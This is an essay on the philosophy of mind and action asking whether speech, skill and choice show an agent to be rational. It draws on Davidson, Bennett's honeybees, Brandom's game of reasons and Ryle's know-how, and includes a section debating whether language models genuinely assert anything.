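# Can behaviour show that an agent is rational? Speech, skill, choice and the reasons behind conduct

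## What the question asks, and what it is to act for a reason

Rationality is, roughly, thinking and acting in line with good reasoning or good reasons. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and biologists do not all mean the same thing by the word, which they apply to people, animals and sometimes machines. People can observe another agent's conduct, including what it says, what it chooses and how well it performs a task, but they do not observe its rationality directly. Philosophers of mind and action ask whether such conduct can show that an agent is rational, and how much it reveals about the reasons behind an action. These questions also matter in practice to anyone who studies animals, because animals cannot explain themselves.

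A small example illustrates most of the difficulty. A woman leaving home to have lunch with a friend takes an umbrella. She believes that it will rain, and the umbrella is one her friend lent her. A neighbour who sees her take it would see the same thing whether she took it to keep dry, to return it, or for both reasons.

### There being a reason, having it, and acting for it

A reason for acting is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent is aware of it. The loan counts in favour of taking the umbrella to lunch even if the woman has forgotten whose umbrella it is. There is a reason for her to take it, but she does not have that reason until she remembers the loan. Even then, she might take the umbrella purely because of the clouds, and so do what the loan favours without acting for that reason.

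Schroeder (2007), in *Having reasons*, makes the same distinctions using two party guests. Ronnie and Freddie both like dancing, and there will be dancing at tonight's party, but only Freddie knows this. The dancing is a reason for each of them to go. Only Freddie can go for that reason, and he might still go for another. If Ronnie turns up, the dancing is not why he came, although his arrival looks just like Freddie's.

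Cases in which the agent's belief is false are harder. Suppose the woman takes her umbrella because she expects rain, but the day stays dry. No coming rain counted in favour of taking it, but it would be odd to say that she took it for no reason. Schroeder discusses a starker case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which Bernie, at a cocktail party, sips from a glass that he believes holds gin and tonic but that actually holds gasoline. The facts count heavily against the sip. Given what Bernie wants and believes, though, the sip makes sense, and it would be strange of him not to take it. Schroeder concludes that having a reason is not simply a matter of there being a reason and knowing about it. He distinguishes an objective relation, which depends on the facts, from a subjective one, which depends on what the agent takes the facts to be. An observer who knows the facts but not the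 agents' beliefs can therefore wrongly judge that Bernie was foolish and that Ronnie knew where the dancing was.

### Davidson's "because"

Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), gives the best-known answer to the question of what makes one of the woman's reasons the one she acted on. He begins with what he calls a primary reason, which pairs a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, even a passing fancy) with a belief that this action is of that kind. The woman has two such pairs. She wants to stay dry and believes that the umbrella will keep her dry; she also thinks that she ought to return what she borrows and believes that taking the umbrella is a way to do so. Each pair makes her action intelligible and shows something to be said for it from her point of view, so the reasonableness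 of the action cannot pick out the pair that moved her.

Davidson pointed out that "she took the umbrella and she wanted to stay dry" can be true when "she took the umbrella because she wanted to stay dry" is false, since only the second sentence gives the reason she acted on. He then claimed that this "because" is causal, so the primary reason for an action is its cause.

Many philosophers of the time, under Wittgenstein's influence, held instead that a reason explains an action by redescribing it and placing it in a familiar pattern. Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe actions but denied that this was enough to explain them. He borrowed an example of a driver who is nearing a turn, knows that he ought to signal, knows that raising his arm is how to do it, and raises his arm. All of this fits the pattern of signalling, but it would also be true of a driver who raised his arm at that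 moment to wave to someone on the pavement. The causal view became widely accepted, and according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, philosophers now often treat it as an obvious truth.

The causal theory has gaps. Davidson noted that having a suitable reason that causes an action is not enough for acting on that reason. Suppose the thought of the loan flusters the woman so much that she snatches up the nearest object, which happens to be the umbrella. Her wish to return it caused her to take it, but she did not take it in order to return it. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that a causal theorist can explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another only by saying that some reasons motivate more strongly, and that an opponent of the causal theory can say this too. The claim that acting for a reason requires a "because" is therefore better supported than any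 particular theory of what that "because" is. This requirement matters most for the question of what conduct reveals, since two people can make the same movements, and even have the same reasons, but differ in which reasons they act on.

One way to find out is to ask her. Davidson thought people usually know their own reasons without consulting evidence, but he allowed that they can be mistaken, particularly when they have two motives and like only one of them. His example is a poisoner who wants both to spare Charles pain and to get him out of the way, and who may be wrong about which motive led to the poisoning.

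Another way is to change the circumstances and watch what she does. If the woman would also have taken the umbrella under a clear sky, that suggests she took it because of the loan. It does not prove this, because the loan might move her only on days when rain has not already led her to take the umbrella.

The neighbour also cannot rely on a law that leads from reasons to actions. Davidson doubted that anyone could sharpen our rough generalisations about reasons into laws that predict accurately, because several reasons bear on a choice and the outcome depends on their relative force. He did not conclude that we cannot know why someone acted. A person who sees a rock break a window knows why it broke, without being able to predict which blows will break which windows.

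### Reasons that the agent need not grasp

The woman at least knows about the rain and the loan, but much behaviour has a good reason behind it that the creature may know nothing about. In *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, Dennett contrasts doing things for reasons with having reasons for doing them. Trees, fungi and bacteria do things for reasons, in his usage, and so does a person who shivers, because shivering helps to keep up body temperature, which is why natural selection has preserved it. Only reasoners have reasons for what they do, and they have them for only some of it. Dennett calls the reasons that no one need have in mind free-floating rationales.

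His main case is stotting, in which a gazelle leaps high into the air while a predator is chasing it. The accepted explanation is that the leap is a signal. Only a strong, fast gazelle can spare the effort during an escape, so the leap is reliable evidence that the animal would be hard to catch, and a lion does better to go after another. The signal must take effort, because if a flick of the tail served instead, frail gazelles could give it too, lions would gain nothing by heeding it, and it would not last.

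The explanation depends on what it would be rational for the lion to conclude, but neither animal needs to draw that conclusion or understand why the leaping works.

Dennett's "doing things for reasons" is therefore much wider than acting for a reason in Davidson's sense, which requires the agent to take the consideration to favour the action. The gazelle may well do the first without the second. Even when an animal does exactly what there is good reason to do, its behaviour does not show that it grasped the reason, because natural selection can produce the same behaviour without anyone grasping the reason.

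### What "rational" means

Whether the gazelle is rational depends partly on what the person asking means by "rational". The zoologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three uses of the word in a 2006 essay on the meanings of rationality.

- Philosophers and psychologists call a belief or an action rational when it comes from reasoning. They judge the process. Someone who reasons well from misleading evidence to a false conclusion passes, and someone who guesses right does not.
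- Economists call choices rational when they are consistent with one another, so that one can describe the chooser as maximising some quantity, which they call utility. They judge the outcome, meaning the pattern of choices, and leave open both how the pattern came about and what the chooser values.
- Biologists, on Kacelnik's account, can call behaviour rational when it maximises fitness, roughly the animal's success in passing on its genes, whether through its own offspring or those of its relatives, in the conditions in which its kind evolved. They too judge the outcome, but against a standard that evolution sets and the animal does not choose.

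Stotting meets the biologists' standard but quite possibly fails the philosophers'. Behaviour can also meet one of the two standards that judge outcomes, the biologists' and the economists', while failing the other. In their commentary *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) report a finding by Kacelnik and two colleagues that satisfying economists' axioms is neither necessary nor sufficient for an animal's behaviour to be biologically adaptive. Consistency is not sufficient because an animal that always preferred the less nourishing of two foods would be consistent but would do badly.

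Philosophers also disagree about what a rational mind has to be like. In *Rationality*, Broome holds that rationality is a property of the mind and that its requirements concern coherence among attitudes such as beliefs and intentions. It requires a person not to believe both a proposition and its negation, and to intend what she believes to be the means to her ends, at least where the means depend on her intending them. It also requires her to intend to do what she believes she ought to do, when she believes that doing it is up to her. Broome calls this requirement enkrasia. If the woman is convinced that she ought to return the umbrella and that doing so is up to her, but she doesn't intend to return it, she fails this requirement, even if she has misremembered and the umbrella was hers all along. On this view, an act is irrational only derivatively, when the attitude that goes with it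 is irrational.

The rival view is that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons. It accounts well for some ordinary judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of astrology. People who call belief in astrology irrational seem to mean that the evidence is strongly against it, not that believers contradict themselves.

Broome replies with a hotel fire. The only way out is to jump from the window, so a guest's actual reasons require him to jump. But the guest has no idea that there is a fire, and believes that his reasons require him not to jump. It is implausible, Broome says, that he would be in any way rational to intend to jump. (A passer-by who could see the flames would find the jump entirely sensible.)

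The example damages any view on which unknown facts settle what is rational. It does less harm to a version that counts only the facts in a person's evidence. In *Reasons and rationality*, Broome discusses Benjamin Kiesewetter's version, on which a person's evidence is what she knows and knowledge is a state of mind. Broome objects that this in effect extends the mind to include whatever facts in the world constitute reasons. He adds that reasons often require a person to get something done, which the mind alone cannot guarantee. For example, two homeowners take the same steps to insure their houses, but a clause neither has read voids one policy because that house has a cedar shingle roof. If neither ever finds out, their minds may be exactly alike, even though only one has insured his house as his reasons required.

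A third option is to keep both notions. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip defend a deep distinction between coherence and reasonableness, on which a person can have one kind of rationality without the other. An observer must work out what the agent believes and intends to judge coherence, and must also work out what evidence the agent had to judge reasonableness.

### Evidence of rationality, or rationality itself

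This leaves two ways of understanding the claim that behaviour can show an agent to be rational. The evidential question is whether behaviour is good evidence of rationality, taken as something distinct from the behaviour, in the way that a rash is evidence of measles. The constitutive question is whether being rational consists in behaving, or being able to behave, in certain ways, as winning a football match consists in scoring more goals than the other side.

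For the economists' and biologists' meanings, the constitutive answer follows easily, since behaviour is what they judge. For the philosophers' meaning, it is disputed. Jonathan Bennett, who in 1964 approached human reasoning by asking what one would have to add to the dances of honeybees, took the constitutive side. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Bennett says that to call behaviour a manifestation of rationality is to make a claim "about the behavior itself", not about what causes it or lies beneath it. But if Broome is right that rationality is a property of the mind, an action can at most be evidence of it.

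The two questions need separate arguments. Ned Block imagines a machine that converses sensibly by looking up stored replies. This example is a problem for the constitutive claim, but someone could accept everything Block says about it and still treat sensible conversation as excellent evidence of intelligence in any creature likely to exist.

"Able to behave" is also ambiguous between a disposition and a capacity. A disposition is what a system would do given an input, while a capacity is what it could do if motive and other internal conditions allowed. Davidson treats the solubility of sugar as a pure disposition because a single test defines it, namely whether the sugar would dissolve if someone put it in water.

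Gilbert Ryle, better known for his account of know-how, analysed motives in a similar way. On his analysis, a man boasts from vanity if his boasting fits the generalisation that, whenever he finds the chance, he does whatever he thinks will win admiration and envy. Davidson reports the objection that a man may boast from vanity just once. Davidson himself thinks that no one can define a desire by the actions it gives reasons for, since it also appears in feelings and in other actions.

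A capacity is tied even more loosely to what an agent does. The woman may be able to weigh a loan against the weather and yet, tired or in a hurry, not do it. One thoughtless morning does not show that she lacks the ability to think, whereas salt that stays solid in water under the right conditions was not soluble. People ordinarily use "rationality" for both the ability and its use. Broome observes that a person who could bring herself to intend the means to her ends, and does not, is less than fully rational: "Ability is not enough; we expect it to be exercised."

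Philosophers who accept that behaviour bears on rationality disagree about which behaviour bears on it most. In one tradition, they find rationality in making assertions and giving reasons for them. To assert something is to put it forward as true and become answerable for it. Philosophers in the other tradition find rationality in doing things well, whether or not the agent can say how or why.

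## Evidence from speech: rationality as asserting and giving reasons

Philosophers have tied reason to speech since Aristotle, but Descartes turned the link into a test. In *Discours de la méthode* (1637), he gave two ways to tell a machine built to resemble a human being from a real person.

One of Descartes's two tests is conversation. He allowed that a machine might utter words, and even respond to touch by asking what you wanted when you touched it in one place and crying out in pain when you touched it in another. But he did not think it could arrange its words in different ways to answer the meaning of whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. The other test is range of action. A machine might do many things as well as a person or better, but it would fail at others, and its failures would reveal that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.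 Reason, he wrote, is a universal instrument that works in every kind of situation, whereas a mechanical part needs a special arrangement for each kind of action. He thought it practically impossible for one machine to contain enough arrangements to deal with everything that happens in a life.

Descartes treated apt speech as evidence of reason, not as what reason consists in. He argued that mechanism could not produce such speech, so a mind must, and his tests therefore depend on his being right about what mechanism can do. Bennett (1988), in *Thoughtful Brutes*, thinks this is a risky basis for separating people from animals. Descartes held that a perfect physical replica of a sheep would behave exactly like a sheep, while a replica of a person would not talk like a person. Antoine Arnauld warned him that people would find it hard to believe that light reflected from a wolf could make a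 sheep run away without the help of a soul. In Bennett's view, nobody at the time knew enough anatomy to be sure either way. Later discoveries about the brain have made Descartes's claim about sheep more plausible and his claim about people less plausible.

Machines now also come very close to doing what he thought they could not. Language models are neural networks that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They give varied and apt replies to most of what people type. Anyone who still relies on the conversation test must accept either that these systems have reason or that something other than reason can produce apt replies.

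Bennett agrees with Descartes that we attribute minds to others on the basis of their behaviour and that no other basis looks plausible. We could infer what someone is thinking from a fact about her brain only if we had already linked brain states of that kind to behaviour. But Descartes did not explain what makes talk a mark of reason.

### Bennett's bees

Bennett had tried to explain this in *Rationality* (1964) by starting with behaviour that nobody thinks is rational and adding to it until it became rational. He began with the dance by which a honeybee directs others to food. The angle between the dance's axis and the vertical equals the angle at the hive between the food and the sun, so a dance thirty degrees off the vertical sends the other bees thirty degrees to one side of the sun.

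Dennett retraces the construction in his essay on the book. An observer can write down rules that the dances fit, but the bees do not have those rules, just as planets do not have the equations that describe their orbits. Bennett calls the dances regular and human talk "rule-guided". This leaves open what would have to change for the bees to have rules of their own.

The bees would have to be able to break the rules. A dance that points the wrong way is not enough, since it might be a malfunction that only the observer classes as an error. Bennett therefore imagines that other bees respond in a recognisable way when, and only when, they have just seen a dance, or a foraging flight after a dance, that they know breaks the rules. For example, a bee that has just come from an empty field might make a special movement on seeing a dance that advertises food there. Bennett calls this denial, but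 admits that it falls short of what a person does in denying something.

Next he gives the bees dances about the past and the future, and about danger as well as food. All dances about the future share one feature and all dances about danger share another, so a bee that knows the rules can perform and follow a dance meaning that there will be danger at a certain place, even if it has never met that combination before.

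If nothing can count against a denial, a single bee could deny every claim and leave the community without a reason for any of them. So the bees must be able to challenge denials, which requires them to criticise reasons as well as conclusions. Bennett adds a kind of denial that a bee performs when and only when it "knows" that another has given a bad reason for a claim. Suppose one bee claims that there is food by the lake today because there was food there yesterday. A second bee has learned that food by the lake often runs out overnight. It can object to the reason even if there is food by the lake today. To make this objection, it must be able to think about yesterday and about what holds in general, because a bad reason of this kind is bad whenever anyone gives it.

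### Why the past and the general matter

By this stage the bees can make dated statements, about particular past events, and universal ones, about what always holds. Bennett thought that rationality first appeared here. He had stipulated that "rationality" would mean whatever intellectual capacity sharply distinguishes humans from all other known species. Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* presents his argument as having two premises. The first is that rationality requires the ability to show in behaviour judgements about the particular past and about what is general. The second is that only linguistic behaviour can be appropriate or inappropriate to anything that is not both particular and present.

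The second of these premises needs some defence. Consider a dog that digs where it buried a bone yesterday. An observer can explain the digging by saying that the dog takes a bone to be there now, even if someone moved the bone in the night. The explanation doesn't have to mention yesterday. But an observer does have to mention it to explain why a person says "there was a bone here yesterday, but it's gone", because nothing now in the ground makes that remark appropriate. Bennett (1986), in *Preface of second edition of Rationality*, states a principle that fits such cases: whether wordless behaviour justifies crediting an animal with a thought involving some concept depends partly on whether an observer needs that concept to describe the circumstances of the behaviour.

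The same principle shows how the premise could be false. If an animal searched for stored food or ignored it depending on how long ago it had stored it, an observer might well need the idea of elapsed time to describe when it searched. Bennett's case for language would then be weaker, at least for thoughts about the past.

Bennett held that "this behaviour manifests rationality" is a claim about the behaviour itself. He came to this view by thinking about why people believe that humans reason and honeybees do not. Hardly anyone who believes this has looked inside a human or a bee. Bennett thought that people's criteria are plainly behavioural, so an account of what they mean should keep to those criteria. Starting with bees also kept him from asking what his own rationality consisted in and answering by introspection. He did not deny that there are private mental states.

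Bennett may not have kept to behaviour, because his definition of a bee's denial depends on what the bee *knows*. Dennett takes the word as a sign that Bennett was leaving strict behaviourism for an account that is objective but still uses mental terms. One could try to tie "knows" to further behaviour, such as the bee's denying dances about a field only after it has visited the field. Without some such link, the definition assumes part of what an observer was supposed to find out.

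In the preface to the second edition, Bennett says that the book began with the puzzle of why an amoeba that oozes away from a drop of acid is not saying, or at least showing that it thinks, that there is acid on that side. He noticed that he had been treating the ability to judge something and the ability to say it as the same, though he did not believe they were. In both 1964 and 1986 he held that a creature without language can have beliefs, but only about what is present and particular.

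In 1986 he still thought his arguments that beliefs about the past and general beliefs require each other, and that both require language, were worth considering. He had retracted these arguments in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976) but now judged the retraction too hasty. He did give up the use he had made of them in interpreting Kant. He had argued that anyone who can think "I think..." has the concept of a self that stretches back into the past, and so must be able to make judgements about the past. He came to see that a thought about something that has a past need not be a thought about its past. He also wrote that the book had little to do with "rationality" in any contemporary sense.

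Bennett kept one inference that looks vulnerable, from the claim that creatures without language cannot *manifest* beliefs about the past to the conclusion that they cannot *have* them. The inference works if having such a belief consists in being able to show it. But someone who regards behaviour only as evidence of belief can accept everything Bennett says about what animals can show and still think that an animal without language might remember the past.

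### Davidson: no belief without language

Wittgenstein remarked that we can say a dog expects his master to beat him, but not that he expects his master to beat him tomorrow. The course notes *Donald Davidson* suggest reading Davidson's paper "Rational Animals" as an explanation and defence of that remark. But the remark is closer to Bennett's view, because it allows the dog an expectation about the present, whereas Davidson's argument, if it works, leaves the dog with no expectations at all.

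In *Rational Animals*, Davidson asks what makes any creature rational, leaving open which animals are. He answers that having propositional attitudes makes a creature rational, however confused, absurd or unjustified those attitudes are. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing that something is so, or wanting or intending it to be so. This standard is less demanding than the coherence Broome requires, but Davidson argues that only speakers meet it. Ludwig reconstructs the argument as follows.

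1. A creature has propositional attitudes only if it has beliefs.
2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has a language.
4. Therefore, only a creature with a language has propositional attitudes.

Davidson supports premise 2 by appealing to surprise. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, and finds none, is surprised. If he had believed nothing about the coin, he would not be. To be surprised, he must notice that what he believed was not so, which takes some grasp of what believing is. Davidson holds that no creature could have beliefs without being capable of this kind of surprise.

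Ludwig doubts the last claim. Some developmental psychologists have argued that children who can already speak go through a stage when they cannot recognise that they had a false belief. Whether or not they are right, such a child seems possible, and nobody would say that she believed nothing. An omniscient being would never be surprised either, and it would be odd to conclude that it had no beliefs. Ludwig still accepts premise 2, but for a different reason. He argues that a believer must be an agent and that an agent has beliefs about which actions lead to which ends, so it must have the concept of an action, which involves the concepts of belief and desire. This inference seems hasty. A cat may believe that pushing the door will open it without having a general concept of action.

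Premise 3 is weaker still. Davidson reasons that the concept of belief involves the concept of error, of a difference between how someone takes things to be and how they are. A creature that has this concept must have some use for it. He finds that use in communication, specifically in what he calls triangulation. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* describes the basic case, in which two people respond in much the same way to the same object while also responding to each other's responses. Suppose two people usually say "cat" at the same moments, but one evening one says "cat" and the other says "fox". Each now has a use for the thought that somebody is wrong, because it lets her keep making sense of what the other says.

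This shows how a creature could come to need the concept of error. But the argument works only if there is no other way, and Ludwig points out two others. A creature could use the concept to correct its own past beliefs when new evidence came in. It could also use it to explain the behaviour of an animal that does not speak, as when someone says that a dog is barking up the wrong tree because it thinks the cat is there.

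A defender of Davidson can answer that a creature may change its expectations without thinking that the old ones were false, much as a thermostat changes state when the room warms up. Learning alone, then, does not show that an animal has a concept of error. But this reply does not show that a creature without language could not have one, so Ludwig seems right that Davidson's argument is inconclusive. Speech may be the clearest evidence that a creature distinguishes what it thinks from what is so, but Davidson has not shown that it is the only possible evidence.

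### Sellars and Brandom: answering for what one says

Some philosophers who put language at the centre of rationality focus less on what must be in a speaker's head than on the commitments a speaker takes on by speaking. The stock example is a parrot trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red. A person reporting colours may make the same sound on the same occasions, and no more reliably. Yet most people would agree that only the person has told us something.

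Wilfrid Sellars argues in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that to call something knowledge is to place a claim in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than to describe a state that someone is in. Robert Brandom built a theory of meaning on this idea. For Brandom (2018), understanding what someone has said means knowing what she has committed herself to by saying it, what would entitle her to that commitment, and what is incompatible with it. He treats an assertion as a move in the "game of giving and asking for reasons".

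Suppose a grower in a packing shed holds up a tomato and tells a colour-blind colleague, "This is red."

- *What she commits herself to.* The tomato is coloured, and it has a surface that takes up space. Given what both of them know about this variety, it is also ripe.
- *What she rules out.* The tomato is not green all over. If she also says that it is, she must give up one claim or the other.
- *What would entitle her to say it.* She has normal eyesight and has looked at the tomato in good light, or someone with normal eyesight has told her its colour.

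Her colleague puts the tomato in the crate for ripe fruit because she said it was red. Then he remembers that the lamp over her bench gives red light, and asks how she knows. She is still committed to the claim that the tomato is red, but her entitlement to that claim is now in doubt. She can restore her entitlement by saying that she looked at the tomato outside, or she can withdraw the claim, in which case he should take the tomato out of the crate. Brandom calls this mutual tracking of commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping". The parrot would have said "red" under the same lamp, but nobody would ask it to defend or withdraw the remark.

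To tell whether someone is asserting something, an observer must look beyond the sentence to what the speaker does before and after it, including actions other than speech. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) recount Brandom's example of a two-year-old who walks confidently into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but does not pick up her favourite toy and run. Brandom concludes that she cannot really mean what she says, because she does not grasp what it calls for. In this respect, asserting well seems to be something a person has to know how to do.

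Brandom says that the norms for using words exist in the practice of treating what people say as correct or incorrect. He rejects regularism, the view that being a reasoner is just having a complicated enough pattern of behaviour, which the tomato case might suggest. If the rule for "red" were simply whatever a speaker regularly does with the word, someone who started calling oranges red would have adopted a new regularity and could not have made a mistake. He also denies that speakers consult an explicit rule each time they speak, since they would then need another rule for applying that one, and so on without end.

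Bennett's bees also treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect, and Dennett remarks that Bennett saw the importance of criticism long before Brandom did. But Bennett and Brandom differ over what criticism is. In Bennett's hive, a denial is more behaviour, and enough behaviour of the right kind makes the bees rational. For Brandom, commitment and entitlement are statuses, and a person has a status partly because others recognise it. He compares this to being a good chess player. I don't become one just by thinking I am, because I need the recognition of people whom I in turn recognise as good judges of chess. On this view, nobody could settle whether a creature gives reasons by studying only that creature.

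### Infants and speechless animals

If only those who can answer for what they say have reasons, babies and nearly all animals seem to have none. Bennett argued that real bees do not dance by convention, because following a convention involves having reasons. Dennett replies that by this standard young children would not be communicating, although they perform thousands of speech acts before they clearly have reasons for what they say. He thinks Bennett was wrong to allow nothing between having reasons and merely behaving regularly. Dennett's free-floating rationales, which are reasons behind behaviour that no one need have in mind, are meant to be an intermediate case.

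Followers of Brandom can accept that children start outside the practice of giving reasons and explain how they come to join it. Adults correct a child's remarks and ask her how she knows, treating her as answerable for what she says before she can fully answer for it, and in time she learns to. This account of learning is believable, but it makes a sharp line between asserting and not asserting hard to defend. The two-year-old who does not understand fire may still understand well enough what it is to say that the cat is in the kitchen, and go there to look for it.

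The case that speechless animals are rational starts from the fact that attributing beliefs and desires to them explains their behaviour well. Hume thought that when animals act as people do, and towards the same ends, we cannot help believing that the causes are alike. Davidson objects that nothing in a dog's behaviour determines exactly what it believes. Suppose Rover chases a cat, loses sight of it, and barks up an oak. He might believe that a cat went up the tree, or that a furry, whiskered quadruped went up the oak, and nothing he does will show which. Davidson holds more generally that beliefs come only in dense networks. If we credit Rover with one belief, we must credit him with many others, and for most of these we have no idea how to tell whether he has them.

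Ludwig replies that many sentences may describe Rover's belief equally well, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius can both record the same temperature. Each sentence attributes more concepts to the dog than he has, but his behaviour still rules out many beliefs, including the belief that the cat has turned into an acorn. This seems a good answer. The indefiniteness shows that English makes finer distinctions than a dog's thoughts do, but it does not follow that he has no thoughts.

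Another doubt is whether animals ever signal for reasons of their own. Bennett discusses experiments by Peter Marler's group at Rockefeller University with cockerels that saw what looked like a predator. A cockerel was most likely to give an alarm call when the next cage held a female of its own species, less likely when it held another male, and almost certain to stay silent when it was empty or held a bird of another species. The call therefore depends on more than the sight of a predator, but the cockerel could see into the next cage, so a fixed response to the two sights together would produce the same results. Bennett wanted to know what the bird would do if it had only indirect evidence of what was in the next cage, and whether experience could change what it took as evidence. In his view, only that kind of flexibility would show that the call was intentional.

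Some of the disagreement about whether animals are rational comes from using "rational" in two senses. It can mean that a creature acts reasonably given what it believes and wants, or that it can reflect on its reasons and argue about them. Ludwig observes that philosophers who think rationality requires language but thought does not, such as Aristotle and Bennett, have in mind reflection or something equally demanding. If they mean only that, an animal's lack of speech counts against its ability to argue but leaves open whether it acts reasonably.

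Speech still gives an observer an agent's own account of its motives, which is hard to get in any other way. Unlike a gazelle, the woman with the umbrella can give such an account for others to check, though it may be wrong.

### Language models in the space of reasons

Language models offer such accounts when asked. They state claims, defend them, and often withdraw them when someone objects. Does this count as taking part in the game of giving and asking for reasons? Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's theory to argue that an AI system can inhabit the space of reasons if it can play this game. He denies that the extreme complexity of deep neural networks prevents systems built on them from qualifying as rational agents, and thinks his view reopens the debate about how transparent algorithms need to be.

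There is a good case for setting complexity aside, since people accept one another's reasons without inspecting one another's neurons. Bennett, too, was careful not to assume that a complicated physical explanation of behaviour makes mental descriptions of it false. But even if Marchettoni's condition is correct, someone still has to show that existing systems meet it, and the dispute is largely about what playing the game of giving and asking for reasons involves.

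Sparrow and Flenady also start from Brandom and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that asserting something is an act for which the speaker is responsible, and that machines cannot be responsible for what they do. They conclude that machines cannot assert anything, and that their outputs justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This is the best published case against the models, because it does not depend on how fluent they are or how they work inside.

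Nearly all of Sparrow and Flenady's argument depends on the premise that machines cannot be responsible. They defend it by arguing that we can hold something responsible only if it could feel remorse and only if punishing it would make sense. We tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and tones of voice, they say, and machines lack expressive faces and bodies. They question what it would mean to say that something like a filing cabinet felt remorse, and hold that no amount of behaviour would show that a machine really felt something and was not pretending. They acknowledge that this reasoning is controversial but say that their argument needs only its conclusion, which most writers on the ethics of AI accept for one reason or another.

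A supporter of Marchettoni could accept that machines are not morally responsible but deny that asserting requires moral responsibility. When the grower in the packing shed turns out to be wrong about the tomato, she owes her colleague a better reason or a retraction, and remorse would be excessive. If she is often wrong, he will stop relying on her. Sparrow and Flenady list exclusion from future discussion of a topic among the ways people hold one another to account for their claims, and people can also stop consulting a machine. To answer this objection, they would have to show that even everyday answerability depends on the capacity for remorse. Brandom's theory gives them some support, because it treats both judgements and actions as commitments, but being answerable for a claim does not obviously require being an appropriate target of punishment.

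When a reliable model outputs a sentence, that can be evidence that the sentence is true, just as a falling barometer gives people a reason to expect rain although it asserts nothing and feels no remorse. But if Sparrow and Flenady are right, the output cannot be testimony, because testimony requires the hearer to rely on a speaker who takes responsibility for what she says.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, bases his case against the models on how they learn. A child learns to speak among people who treat her remarks as right or wrong and hold her to them, whereas a model learns which words tend to follow which. On Sambrotta's view, even after training on human feedback, a model still conforms to statistical patterns without following any rule of inference. He grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted,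 but calls the results simulations of assertion. He also rejects the idea that models are "proto-asserters", partway to asserting as young children are, because he thinks they respond to the wrong kind of norm.

Sambrotta's argument is weaker than Sparrow and Flenady's. Knowing that a system learned from statistics is not enough to show what it learned. Sambrotta needs a reason to think that tracking patterns in words could never amount to understanding which claims follow from which, and the contrast with childhood does not give one.

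Muhammad experimented on a language model's explanation, first pushing its vocabulary towards morally loaded terms and then stipulating an empirical finding that clashed with one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but in Muhammad's judgement it did not cleanly own its withdrawals. That judgement is partly a matter of interpretation, because it depends on what counts as owning a withdrawal. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes a more systematic, numerical measure based on what a speaker may not deny after making a claim. Someone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France cannot coherently deny that Paris is a city in France.

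A poor score on such a measure would suggest that a model does not reason. But a perfect score would not persuade Sambrotta, who would call it conformity to a pattern, or Sparrow and Flenady, who hold that the model cannot answer for what it says. Both sides can agree about every sentence a model produces and still disagree about whether it has asserted anything.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes an intermediate view, on which models generate candidate moves in the game and humans determine the standing of those moves. This describes present practice fairly well. When a lawyer files a brief that a model drafted, the court holds the lawyer to it. But if standing depends on recognition, as Brandom thinks, people could change this arrangement by holding the models themselves to their claims, even if what the models write stayed the same. That alone would not make the models reasoners,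 because recognition has to be mutual, and a model would also have to hold people to their claims.

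## Evidence from skilled performance: rationality as knowing how

A good cook tastes a sauce, adds salt and stops at the right moment. She asserts nothing, and she may have little to say if asked how she knew when to stop. Most people would still call her cooking intelligent. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that the intelligence is in the cooking itself, not in thinking behind it.

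Ryle gave the paper as his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society in November 1945. He argued against the view, which he thought dominant among philosophers, that an action is intelligent only because the agent considers certain propositions, especially rules and maxims for doing it, and lets them guide her. He called those who held this view intellectualists. Their view makes skilled conduct at most a clue to reasoning that goes on out of sight, whereas Ryle's implies that someone who watches a skilled cook is watching her exercise her intelligence.

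### Two regresses

Ryle's main argument is that nobody could meet the intellectualist's condition, because meeting it would take an endless series of acts.

1. An act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable maxim, and does so intelligently.
2. Considering a maxim is also an act, which people perform well or badly. The cook might call to mind a rule for stews when she is making a custard.
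3. So she considers the maxim intelligently only if she has first considered, intelligently, a further maxim about which maxims to consider.
4. The same is true of that further act, and of the one before it, so no intelligent act could ever begin.

Ryle compares this to a world in which nobody has any money, where nobody could borrow any either.

Ian Gallie replied in 1948 that the first premise could be either a definition or a generalisation. As a definition, it explains intelligent acts by other intelligent acts, which is so plainly circular that it hardly needs refuting. As a generalisation about practical acts, it need not apply to acts of thinking, so the regress stops at step 3. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle’s “Intellectualist Legend” in Historical Context*, considers the related complaint that Ryle was attacking a view nobody held. He finds very similar views in the philosophers G. F. Stout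 and Susan Stebbing, and thinks they held something like Gallie's circular definition but stated it less bluntly.

Kremer's history shows that Ryle did not invent his opponent, but Gallie's dilemma still limits what Ryle's regress argument proves. The argument shows that being intelligent cannot consist in following an earlier intelligent act. Someone could still hold that thoughts are intelligent in their own right and that deeds are intelligent only because of the thoughts behind them. Ryle needs examples to answer that position, and his best are jokes. Making a joke and seeing one both take intelligence, but people do not do either by working through an argument.

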